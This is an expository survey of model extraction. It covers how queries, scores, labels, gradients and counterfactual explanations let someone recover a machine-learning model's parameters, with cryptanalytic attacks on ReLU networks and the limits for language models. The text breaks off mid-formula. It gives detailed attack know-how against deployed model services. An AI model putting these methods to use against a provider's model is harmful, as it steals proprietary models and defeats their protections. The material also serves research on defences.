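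### Rounding and label-only answers as protection

A provider that wants to keep its model secret can return less information, and the mildest way to do this is to round its scores. In 2016, the machine-learning service BigML rounded its scores to five decimal places, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their extraction of multi-class logistic regressions with rounded scores and found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies built from labels alone.

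A score with five decimals has about 100,000 possible values, so by the counting bound it carries up to 16.6 bits. A score with two decimals carries up to 6.7 bits, and a two-way label carries up to 1. The querier can recover some of the precision lost to rounding by varying the input. With income at 1, the loan scorer's rounded answer switches from 0.38 to 0.37 at a debt of about 1.0036, where the unrounded score must be 0.375. Bisection can locate that debt as precisely as the service allows debts to be entered. This method would fail if the bank accepted only whole units of debt.

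Rounding worked better for decision trees. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score to identify which leaf, or end point, of the tree an input had reached, and rounding gave different leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees they tested. The attack on two others weakened only when scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not affect the attack on trees that predict a number rather than a class.

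Copying a model takes many more queries when it returns only labels, without scores. For two-class linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover the parameters by searching for boundary points, 50 times as many as with scores. Another method used fewer queries by training a copy on labels for points near the copy's own estimated boundary. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Multi-class models took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with scores. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 2,050 queries would have cost about $1 and 26,000 about $13.

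Copying small neural networks, with roughly a thousand parameters on average, took 108,200 labels, or about $54 at the same price. The copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker would save money by buying more queries instead of using the service. Returning only labels can therefore help deter attackers when queries are expensive or the provider caps them. Under the cap of 50 queries a day from the earlier example, 26,000 queries would take 520 days.

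A language model's text can reveal a lot even without log-probabilities. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a 500-token answer up to about 8,300. Predictable wording and random sampling greatly reduce the useful information, but the answer can still carry far more than a ten-class label. Withholding log-probabilities therefore restricts a chatbot's customers much less than withholding scores restricts a classifier's.

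## What any number of queries can and cannot determine

A querier with unlimited money and full-precision scores still couldn't tell apart two models that give the same answer to every input. Neural networks supply endless examples of such pairs. Many networks use a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one input and two ReLU units might compute

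f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3)

The output is 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 2 until it reaches 4 at x = 3, and then rises with slope 1. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights in the file but not the sum. The developer can also rescale a unit. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying everything inside the first ReLU by 2 and halving the weight in front of it gives

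f(x) = ReLU(2x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3)

These weights differ, but the function is the same at every x. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100! ways, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and each unit has a continuous range of possible scales.

Someone who only wants to predict or copy the model's answers can use any of these versions equally well. The differences between them matter for questions about the model file itself, such as how many units the network has. A developer could add a thousand units with output weights of zero, and no query would reveal them.

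### Why a finite experiment leaves other possibilities

Real queriers also have to stop at some point. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the American mathematician Edward Moore studied how this limits what they can learn. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it from one state to another, and its output depends on its state. Moore proved that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would produce the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in a further experiment. One way to build the other machine is to copy the original and add a counter that changes the behaviour once the input is longer than any sequence the experimenter tried.

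Neural networks have the same problem. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, describe a network that is zero almost everywhere:

g(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

Between a and a + δ, the output of g rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero, making a small bump. If a querier has tested f at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, the network f + g gives the same five answers. The developer could make the bump as tall as they liked by increasing the output weights. A finer grid of queries rules out wide bumps but always leaves gaps for narrower ones.

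An experimenter who knows that a machine has at most n states, and can reset it to its starting state, can learn everything about how it behaves by trying every input sequence of length 2n − 2. This works because any two such machines that behave differently must differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 symbols. The states of both machines, at most 2n in all, can be grouped by the output they display. The groups can then be split by the outputs that follow one more symbol, then two, and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will either. The process starts with at least two groups and can't end with more than 2n, so it finishes within 2n − 2 rounds. With two input symbols, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sequences to try for 10 states and about 275 billion for 20 states.

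Even then, the experimenter has learned the machine's behaviour but not its internal structure. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes two ten-state machines with different internal structures, each able to reproduce everything the other does. It also shows that merging all the states that no input sequence can distinguish gives a smallest machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Queries can identify at most this smallest machine. Without a reset, an experimenter may be unable to work out which state even a known machine started in, because each test moves it to another state.

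### A lock with 22 states

For some machines, no method does much better than trying every sequence. One example is a combination lock that opens only if someone resets it and then enters the right 20 decimal digits. It needs just 22 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for having made a mistake. Even if the experimenter knows everything about the design except the code, each failed attempt rules out only one of 10²⁰ codes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

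The counting bound in the previous section gives a minimum of 67 yes-or-no answers, which shows that the bound can be far below the number actually needed. The lock is hard because nearly every answer is "no". If it clicked after each correct digit, the experimenter would need at most 10 tries per digit, or 200 in total, although the lock would have the same number of states. A language model with a hidden trigger, which behaves normally until a particular phrase appears, can be hard to test for the same reason.

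### Learning a machine with L*

Dana Angluin's 1987 paper *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* shows what extra help would make such machines easy to learn. Angluin's algorithm, L*, relies on a teacher who answers two types of question. A membership query is an ordinary query to an oracle. An equivalence query presents a complete guess at the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the guess and the machine differ.

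Suppose the bank has a program that reads a customer's repayment history, written as P for each month paid and M for each month missed. It answers 1, for good standing, until the customer misses two months in a row, and 0 from then on. L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry is the program's answer to the history followed by the continuation. If two histories have different rows, they must lead to different states, because the program answers differently when some continuation is added to both.

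L* begins with the empty history, P and M, and gets the answer 1 for all three. Since the rows are identical, its first guess is a machine with one state that always answers 1. The teacher replies with the counterexample MM, for which the program answers 0. L* adds MM to the table, along with its one-month extensions and those of M. The empty history and M still have the same row, but a further M leads to 1 after the empty history and to 0 after M. They can't be the same state, so L* adds a column for the continuation M:

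| History | Then nothing | Then M |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 0 |
| MM | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 |
| MP | 1 | 1 |
| MMP | 0 | 0 |
| MMM | 0 | 0 |

The table has three different rows, so the new guess has three states: up to date, one month missed, and in default. The rows also give the moves between states. For example, MP has the same row as the empty history, so a customer who pays after one missed month is up to date again. If an extended history had produced a new row, L* would have added another state. The teacher confirms this guess. In total, L* has asked about 11 different histories and made two equivalence queries.

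Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state. If the smallest machine has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows roughly with n² times the length of the longest counterexample. This holds for the combination lock too. The first guess is a lock that never opens, and the only counterexamples are inputs that open it, so the teacher has to reveal the code that the experimenter might have spent 3,200 years looking for.

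### When nobody can confirm the guess

An API answers membership queries but has no way to confirm a guess about the whole model. Angluin's substitute is to draw random inputs, send them to the model, and accept the guess if it matches every answer. A guess that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes m independent tests with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm)

To keep this probability below δ, the querier needs m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 300 tests are enough for one guess. Later guesses need slightly more, so that the total risk over all guesses stays below δ.

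The result is a weaker guarantee, which learning theorists call "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The accepted guess may be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, and there is a 5% chance that it is worse than that. The 1% applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the bank's customers miss each payment independently with probability 1%, and the querier tests realistic 12-month histories, of which only about 0.11% contain two missed months in a row. The guess that every customer is in good standing then has about a 72% chance of passing 300 tests, even though it is wrong about every customer in default. Drawing P and M with equal probability would expose the mistake almost immediately.

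No such change helps with the lock. The prediction "it never opens" is wrong for only one in 10²⁰ random codes, but it is wrong nearly every time the lock's owner types in a code.

Querying a model to copy it is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the version in which the learner can make up its own inputs. To reach error ε on a linear classifier with d inputs, learning from random examples takes on the order of d/ε labels, while active learning takes about d·log(1/ε) under suitable distributions. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the first figure by 100 but only doubles the second. In the paper's experiments, about 900 queries, costing $0.09 at Amazon's prices, were enough to extract most linear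 classifiers. When the service randomly changed some answers, without regard to the input, the cost rose to $3.65. These savings depend on knowing that the model is linear, just as the search through short sequences depends on knowing the maximum number of states.

Without a teacher, the querier also has to decide when to stop. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) gave language models two examples of what a short Python function does, let them query the function and decide when to stop, and asked them to describe it. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model and the best one tested, scored 2 or lower out of 5 on more than 45% of the 741 functions. Most models did about as well with only the two examples. The strongest models often became confident in a guess and stopped before exploring enough. An automated judge gave the scores, and newer models may do better.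 But people with graduate-level training in computer science could have worked out some of the functions that every model failed on, so queries could have revealed enough to describe those functions.

### Networks that queries can learn

The easiest neural networks to learn from queries have a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Chen and colleagues' 2021 algorithm was the first to learn any such ReLU network efficiently. It returns a copy whose average squared error on normally distributed inputs is at most ε. It is efficient in that the number of queries and the running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, the number of units, the size of the weights and 1/ε.

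The algorithm uses the fact that a ReLU network's output along any straight line consists of straight segments, with the slope changing where a unit switches on or off. In the example f, the slope rises by 2 at x = 1 and falls by 1 at x = 3, which is enough to write the function down. Practical methods for recovering weights also look for these kinks, often by bisection. They compare the slope at the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends and continue with a half where the slopes differ. Bisection can miss a bump, because the slope may be zero at all three points.

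Chen and colleagues instead divide the line into equal intervals and compare the slopes in all of them. They prove that kinks may be too close together to separate only when a group of units is so similar that a much smaller network can approximate the group. A regression then combines the recovered units into a copy. The number of queries grows with a power of 1/ε. It cannot grow only logarithmically, as it does with bisection, because finding a bump of width δ takes about 1/δ queries.

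*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that can make an exact copy of any ReLU network with one hidden layer, except for a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would fall in that set with probability zero. Adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to each weight, where d is the number of inputs, makes the algorithm efficient with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵈ.

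The bump shows why such a small change can help. If the first output weight in g is 1.001 instead of 1, the slope to the right of the bump is 0.001 instead of zero, and bisection can detect a kink somewhere to the left. However, the algorithm requires exact outputs from the oracle. A service that rounds its answers could hide a slope as small as 2⁻³⁰.

Daniely and Granot also recover some networks with two hidden layers. The first hidden layer can't have more units than the network has inputs, and any change in a first-layer unit's output must affect the final answer. The second condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. In both cases the algorithm recovers the function and not the original weights. It may, for example, return f as

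2(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x − 3)

where the first unit now switches on to the left of 1 and a straight line makes up the difference.

### Networks that hide a cryptographic function

Deeper networks can be impossible to learn efficiently, even for a querier who chooses every input. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that no efficient algorithm without the short secret key can distinguish their outputs from random ones. A copy that predicted the outputs for new inputs would make them distinguishable from random outputs, which nobody can predict.

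Pseudorandom functions take bits as input, whereas ReLU networks take real numbers. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) therefore have the network convert each number into a bit according to its sign. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so numbers very close to zero produce values in between. Another part of the network detects inputs containing such numbers and sets the output to zero. The network computes the pseudorandom function on all other inputs. The construction needs only a fixed number of layers, however many inputs the network has.

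The theorem holds if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. Decisional Diffie-Hellman concerns certain number-theory problems involving powers. Learning with Errors is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors.

The obstacle here is computation, not a shortage of information. If the key has 128 bits, a few hundred bits of output will normally be consistent with only one key, so a short transcript determines the function. But the obvious way to find the key is to try up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities. With the combination lock, by contrast, the querier lacks the information until an attempt succeeds.

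Still, the same types of network are considerably easier to learn from chosen inputs than from random examples. Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that learning from random examples is already hard with two hidden layers, under an assumption related to Learning with Errors. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for a single hidden layer when the answers contain slight random noise, again under a cryptographic assumption.

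| Hidden layers | From random examples | From chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| One | Hard with slight noise | Efficient for every network, approximately |
| Two | Hard | Exact and efficient for some networks |
| More, up to a fixed number | Hard | Hard |

A "hard" entry means that, under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm works for every network of that type. The 2022 paper left open exactly how many layers make a network hard to learn from queries. Answering this seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is a long-standing open problem.

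A company can't rely on these theorems to protect an ordinary trained model. Their proofs use networks whose weights encode a cryptographic function to show that no algorithm succeeds on every network. There is no reason to expect training on loan records or photographs to produce such weights. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had already tested methods for extracting deeper networks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. To show that a particular model is safe, the company would need a proof about networks like that one.

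An auditor can infer little from success on typical networks when a model's owner wants to hide something, because the owner could deliberately build in a function that is hard to learn from queries.

### When code reveals more than queries

Anyone who has a program's code can also query it by running it, so the code reveals at least as much as query access does. Cryptographers have asked whether a developer could scramble the code so thoroughly that it would reveal nothing more. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues define an obfuscator as a tool that rewrites a program as a "virtual black box". The new version must compute the same thing as the original, and anything an efficient algorithm can work out from the new code, another efficient algorithm must be able to work out from query access alone. They prove that no such obfuscator works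 for all programs.

The proof uses something much like the combination lock. Choose two secret strings, α and β, each 128 bits long, and write three programs:

- The lock returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- The dummy returns zeros whatever its input.
- The checker takes a program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

A single package can combine the checker with either the lock or the dummy. Someone with only query access would have to guess a 128-bit string to tell which one it contains, because both versions return zeros for practically every input. Someone with the code can run the package's checker on its other program, and the checker returns 1 for the lock and 0 for the dummy. They don't have to find α or understand the code. The checker only has to run the program, so this works however much the obfuscator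 has scrambled it.

A neural network is closer to a circuit, which takes inputs of fixed length that may be too short to hold the circuit's own description. Barak and colleagues extend the proof to circuits by using encryption. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the proof even covers circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate returns 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, as the units of early neural networks did. The result also holds if the obfuscator is allowed to change an answer occasionally.

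Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is somewhat contrived, and that other ways of making programs unintelligible could still be useful. The theorem also doesn't apply to every function. If an efficient algorithm can recover a function exactly from queries, as Daniely and Granot's can for most networks with one hidden layer, the developer can run that algorithm and publish the copy it produces. Anyone with query access could have made the same copy, so the published code reveals nothing extra. Nobody has such an algorithm for large language models, so a developer who gives customers a scrambled copy of one can't assume that it reveals only what the API would.

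## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

The bank's loan scorer has three parameters, and a querier who knows its architecture can recover all of them from the three answers in the first transcript. The querier first undoes the sigmoid, which converts each score p into the weighted sum ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Query (income, debt) | Score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 |
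| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.076 | −2.498 |

With no income and no debt, the weighted sum is the constant, 0.498. One unit of income raises the sum by 2.000, and one unit of debt lowers it by 2.996. The bank's actual parameters are 0.5, 2 and −3, and the small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals.

If the bank rounded to two decimals, the scores would be 0.62, 0.92 and 0.08, and the same steps would give weights of about 1.95 and −2.93. The sigmoid is nearly flat at high and low scores, so rounding a score there causes a larger error in the weighted sum. An error of 0.005 in the score shifts the sum by about 0.02 when the score is near 0.5, but by about 0.07 when it is near 0.92. Fitting the weights to more than three answers would reduce the error.

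A querier who sees only labels can use the boundary point already found by bisection, at an income of 1 and a debt of about 0.833. With no income, the label changes at a debt of about 0.167. The weighted sum is zero at both points, so

0.167·w + c = 0 and v + 0.833·w + c = 0

where v and w are the weights on income and debt, and c is the constant. Setting w to −3 gives v = 2 and c = 0.5, but any positive multiple of these parameters fits equally well, including the steeper scorer mentioned earlier. One approved applicant rules out the negative multiples, which would swap approvals and refusals. The querier also has to know the cutoff. If the bank approved only scores of 0.7 or more, its labels would look exactly like those of a bank with a cutoff of 0.5 and a constant of −0.35.

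### Extraction from commercial services

A model of this type with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 scores are normally enough. Tramèr and colleagues began the practical work on model extraction in 2016 by solving such equations using scores from Amazon's service. They trained the target models in their own accounts, using public data. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to extract a model that recognised handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds to extract one trained on census records. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. At about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, the larger extraction would have cost 15 cents.

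Decision trees have no equations to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for the paths through them. Suppose another bank's tree gives a score of 0.31 to anyone with income below 1. It gives everyone else 0.90 if their debt is below 0.4 and 0.55 otherwise. The querier starts with an applicant who has an income of 2 and no debt, and gets 0.90. Raising the debt changes the score to 0.55, and the querier uses bisection to find the threshold, 0.4. Lowering the income changes the score to 0.31, and the same method finds the threshold at 1. The querier then repeats the search from an applicant in each newly found leaf, and stops when no new scores appear.

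On BigML, this method recovered a tree trained on German credit records with 1,150 queries in about 11 minutes. A tree trained on a survey about steak took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. Most of the time was spent waiting for BigML, which took about half a second to answer each query.

### What explanations give away

A bank that explains its decisions can reveal its model's parameters even faster. LIME's explanation for the applicant (1, 1) had slopes of 0.47 for income and −0.70 for debt. Because the model uses a sigmoid, each slope at a score of p is roughly the weight times p(1 − p), which is 0.378 × 0.622 = 0.235 here. Dividing the slopes by 0.235 gives weights of 2.00 and −2.98, and the constant can then be calculated from the score. If the bank sent this explanation along with the score, the applicant could work out the whole model from one answer.

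Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied the same problem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer when the service returns gradients. The gradient of such a network is a sum with one term for each unit that is switched on. If two very close inputs have different gradients, usually just one unit has switched between them. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives all of that unit's input weights, up to a common factor. Recovering a network with h units takes on the order of h·log h gradient queries, however many input features it has, provided that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

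Gradients save many queries because each one contains so many numbers. A network with 784 inputs and 128 units has about 100,000 weights. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, so about 128 gradients could contain as much information as 100,000 single scores. Milli and colleagues also tried simply training a copy to match the gradients. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that on handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on labels needed 1,000. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

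Many services explain a refusal with a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that, for a linear model and ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to recover the decision boundary exactly. For the applicant (1, 1), the counterfactual is at about (1.077, 0.885). The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of 0.077 and −0.115 are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 to −3. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, which determines the constant.

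The result depends on how the bank measures distance. If it minimises the sum of the changes, it will advise the applicant to change only the debt, to 0.833, which gives a point on the boundary but not the ratio of the weights. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 such counterfactuals are enough for a model with p inputs. If the bank gives advice that would still work after small changes in the applicant's figures, the total number of queries doubles, because each counterfactual needs an ordinary query as well. The proofs also assume that the service finds the exact optimum and allows any real number as an input. A bank that gave advice in whole thousands of dollars would reveal less.

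Counterfactuals also help a querier copy more complicated models. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used few queries to train accurate copies of models built on real-world data. Counterfactuals lie at the edge of their class, so a copy trained on them as if they were typical examples ends up with its boundary in the wrong place. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) deals with this problem and gives probabilistic guarantees for ReLU networks.

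Milli and colleagues conclude that a company offering gradient explanations would effectively reveal its model. The company may want to keep its model secret, but a regulator may reasonably decide that a defendant's or borrower's need for an explanation matters more.

### Finding the kinks

Most services return no gradients, but a querier can estimate them from differences between the scores of nearby inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats recovering the weights as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key, the input as the message and the score as the ciphertext. Cryptographers expect a cipher to protect its key even from someone who can choose the messages, but nobody designs networks to meet that standard.

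The attack looks for kinks, and the earlier example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), shows the basic steps. The querier estimates the slope at 0, 2 and 4 from pairs of nearby queries:

| x | f(x) | Slope | Straight line through the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2x − 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | x + 1 |

The first two lines meet at x = 1 and the last two at x = 3. Two more queries confirm that f(1) = 0 and f(3) = 4, as expected if there are no other kinks in between. The slope therefore changes by +2 at 1 and by −1 at 3, and these changes are the weights that multiply the two units. When there are many kinks, the querier isolates them by bisection.

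When a network has several inputs, the querier measures the change of slope separately for each one. Suppose one of many hidden units computes ReLU(2·income − 3·debt + 0.5), and the final sum multiplies its output by 4. One point where the unit switches is (0, 1/6). On one side of this point the unit adds nothing to the slopes, and on the other it adds 8 for income and −12 for debt. Every other unit adds the same amount to the slopes on both sides, so subtracting one side's slopes from the other's leaves only this unit's contribution. The changes of 8 and −12 are in the same ratio as the unit's weights, 2 and −3. The constant follows because the unit's weighted sum, including the constant, is zero at the kink. The querier doesn't need to know the common factor, since scaling the weights and constant by a positive number doesn't change the function if the unit's multiplier in the final sum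 is divided by the same number.

However, the subtraction doesn't show which side of the kink the unit is active on. In the example f, the change of +2 at x = 1 fits both 2·ReLU(x − 1), which switches on there, and 2·ReLU(1 − x), which switches off. The kink at 3 is ambiguous in the same way. Of the four combinations, only the original is flat to the left of 1, so a querier who knows that the network has no other terms can determine both signs. In larger networks, the querier can test one unit at a time by raising and then lowering its weighted sum while holding the others fixed. The output stays the same in the direction where the unit is off. This works only if the querier can move each unit independently by changing the inputs, which is impossible if the layer has more units than inputs.

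### Working through the layers

Once the querier has the weights and signs of the first layer, they can calculate that layer's output for any input. They can then treat the second layer as the first and repeat the process until they reach the network's output. Carlini and colleagues, who call this peeling off a layer, had to solve several problems to make it work.

A search along a line finds kinks from every layer but doesn't show which layer each one came from, so the querier runs the first-layer calculation on all of them. Different kinks from the same first-layer unit give the same weights. Kinks from deeper layers give results that don't match each other, so the querier can discard them.

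The querier no longer chooses the inputs directly in the second layer. On average, half of the first-layer units are off at any point, and the second-layer weights on their outputs have no effect there, so each kink reveals only part of a unit's weights. The querier combines partial results from different kinks, using the weights they share to check that the results belong to the same unit and to put them on the same scale.

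Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third layer impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines the weights of the layers already recovered before moving on. These are some of their results:

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
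|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The largest network recognised handwritten digits, and extracting it took less than an hour. The copies' errors are so small that the copies are practically identical to the originals. The method assumes that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers and that the querier knows its architecture, can enter any numbers as inputs and sees the full score.

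Finding the signs was still impractical for wide layers. When the querier couldn't test the units one at a time, the 2020 method tried every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. At a kink, the querier makes a small change to the input that affects the target unit much more than the others, and then makes the opposite change. The output tends to move more in the direction where the unit is on, because the ReLU blocks the change when the unit is off. A single comparison can give the wrong sign, but comparisons at 200 points were enough to determine the sign of most units.

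They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time doesn't include recovering the weights up to a factor, which the querier must do first using the 2020 method.

### Extraction from labels alone

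In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed that labels can be enough to recover a two-class ReLU network up to a common factor, as boundary points were for the loan scorer. Cryptographers had regarded label-only answers as a defence, since labels don't change at most kinks and so reveal no slopes. The method took several hours on a single processor core for networks with up to about 100,000 parameters.

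The networks were smaller than that number suggests. None had more than four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters were weights on a very large number of inputs. The computation grows roughly as n·2^(n² + n + k), where n is the number of hidden units and k the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, four units require about 17 million steps and ten units about 5 × 10³⁴.

Later in 2024, a different team (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues) claimed to have removed this barrier in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. In their method, the querier looks for bends in the decision boundary. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose debt is at most 0.2 + ReLU(income − 1). The boundary is flat at a debt of 0.2 until income reaches 1, and then it slopes upwards. A querier who follows the boundary using labels alone will find this bend,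 which is where the ReLU unit switches on. Each bend therefore reveals a point where some unit's weighted sum is zero. Several bends from the same unit determine its weights up to a scaling factor, and the querier can again work through the network layer by layer.

Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units. They also state that the number of queries and the running time are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

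### Units that never switch

The claim that label-only extraction takes polynomial time assumes that the querier can find bends for every unit. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) tested this assumption on trained networks and found units that stayed on or stayed off through very many queries. In deeper networks, some units switched only after exponentially many queries.

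A unit that is always off can be ignored because it never affects the output. A unit that is always on passes information to the next layer but produces no kink or bend from which to recover its weights. Earlier papers treated always-on units as rare or harmless. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, for instance, expected the next layer's weights to absorb them. Ito and colleagues show that ignoring even one always-on unit causes errors large enough to stop a label-only attack.

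When a unit is always on, a querier can recover the missing information from the next layer, whose units do switch and whose bends depend partly on what the always-on unit passes to them. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original as long as the unit stays on. Suppose the unit switches off for only one input in a trillion. A querier would need about a trillion random queries to see this happen once, but can treat the unit as always on if a copy that is wrong on at most one input in a trillion is acceptable. Units that rarely switch are therefore an obstacle to making an exact copy, but they matter much less to a querier who only wants to reproduce the model's usual behaviour.

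In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo point out that the 2024 experiments on trained networks used white-box access to recover the signs. The code calculated the directions of the boundary from the weights and read off the units' internal states, whereas someone with only query access would have to estimate both from noisy searches. A later version of the 2024 paper added a fully black-box demonstration, but on a network whose weights were constructed artificially rather than learned from data. The headline figure of 935,370 parameters is therefore not evidence that label queries alone can recover a trained network of that size.

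The 2026 paper replaces this step with one that needs no further queries. The new step compares the direction of a unit's weights with the directions of the decision boundary on either side of each bend. The angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is active. With 50 bends per unit, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a network trained on handwritten digits.

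Ito and colleagues then extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on pictures of digits and clothing, using only labels throughout. This seems to be the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but the agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower. The largest of these networks had 96 hidden units, compared with 832 in the 2024 experiment.

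### When the architecture is unknown

Almost all these methods need the number of layers and the width of each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover both along with the weights. They guess that a layer has one unit, run part of the extraction, and increase the guess until the results show that it is right. If the layer has 16 units and the guess is 20, the weight vectors in the next layer end in four zeros, one for each unit that doesn't exist. The method worked on a range of networks in complete black-box tests, but it needs the full scores. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

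A company therefore can't count on hiding the architecture of a small ReLU network. Rounding the scores is not a reliable defence either. It disrupts the original attack by hiding small differences, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) points out that extraction can succeed even from labels. The paper then attacks TraintoDefend, a defence that trains units to have similar weights so that the querier struggles to tell which observations belong to which unit.

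### How far this is from a production language model

These methods would not work unchanged on large language models. Language models take tokens as input, and a querier can't change a token by a tiny amount the way it can raise a loan applicant's income by 0.001. They also use attention, which combines information from each token with information from the tokens before it. Attention multiplies internal numbers by one another and applies a softmax, so the model's output would not consist of straight segments even if every unit were a ReLU.

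Many language models use smooth units, often GELU, instead of ReLUs. These units bend gradually and have no kinks to find. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered the ReLU the only assumption their method could not do without. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers weights from GELU units by measuring how sharply the output curves, but the querier has to send inputs directly to one block inside the model and read that block's output, which no ordinary API allows.

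The same paper shows how a querier can adapt to rounding. To measure curvature at x, the querier calculates

(f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2·f(x)) / h²

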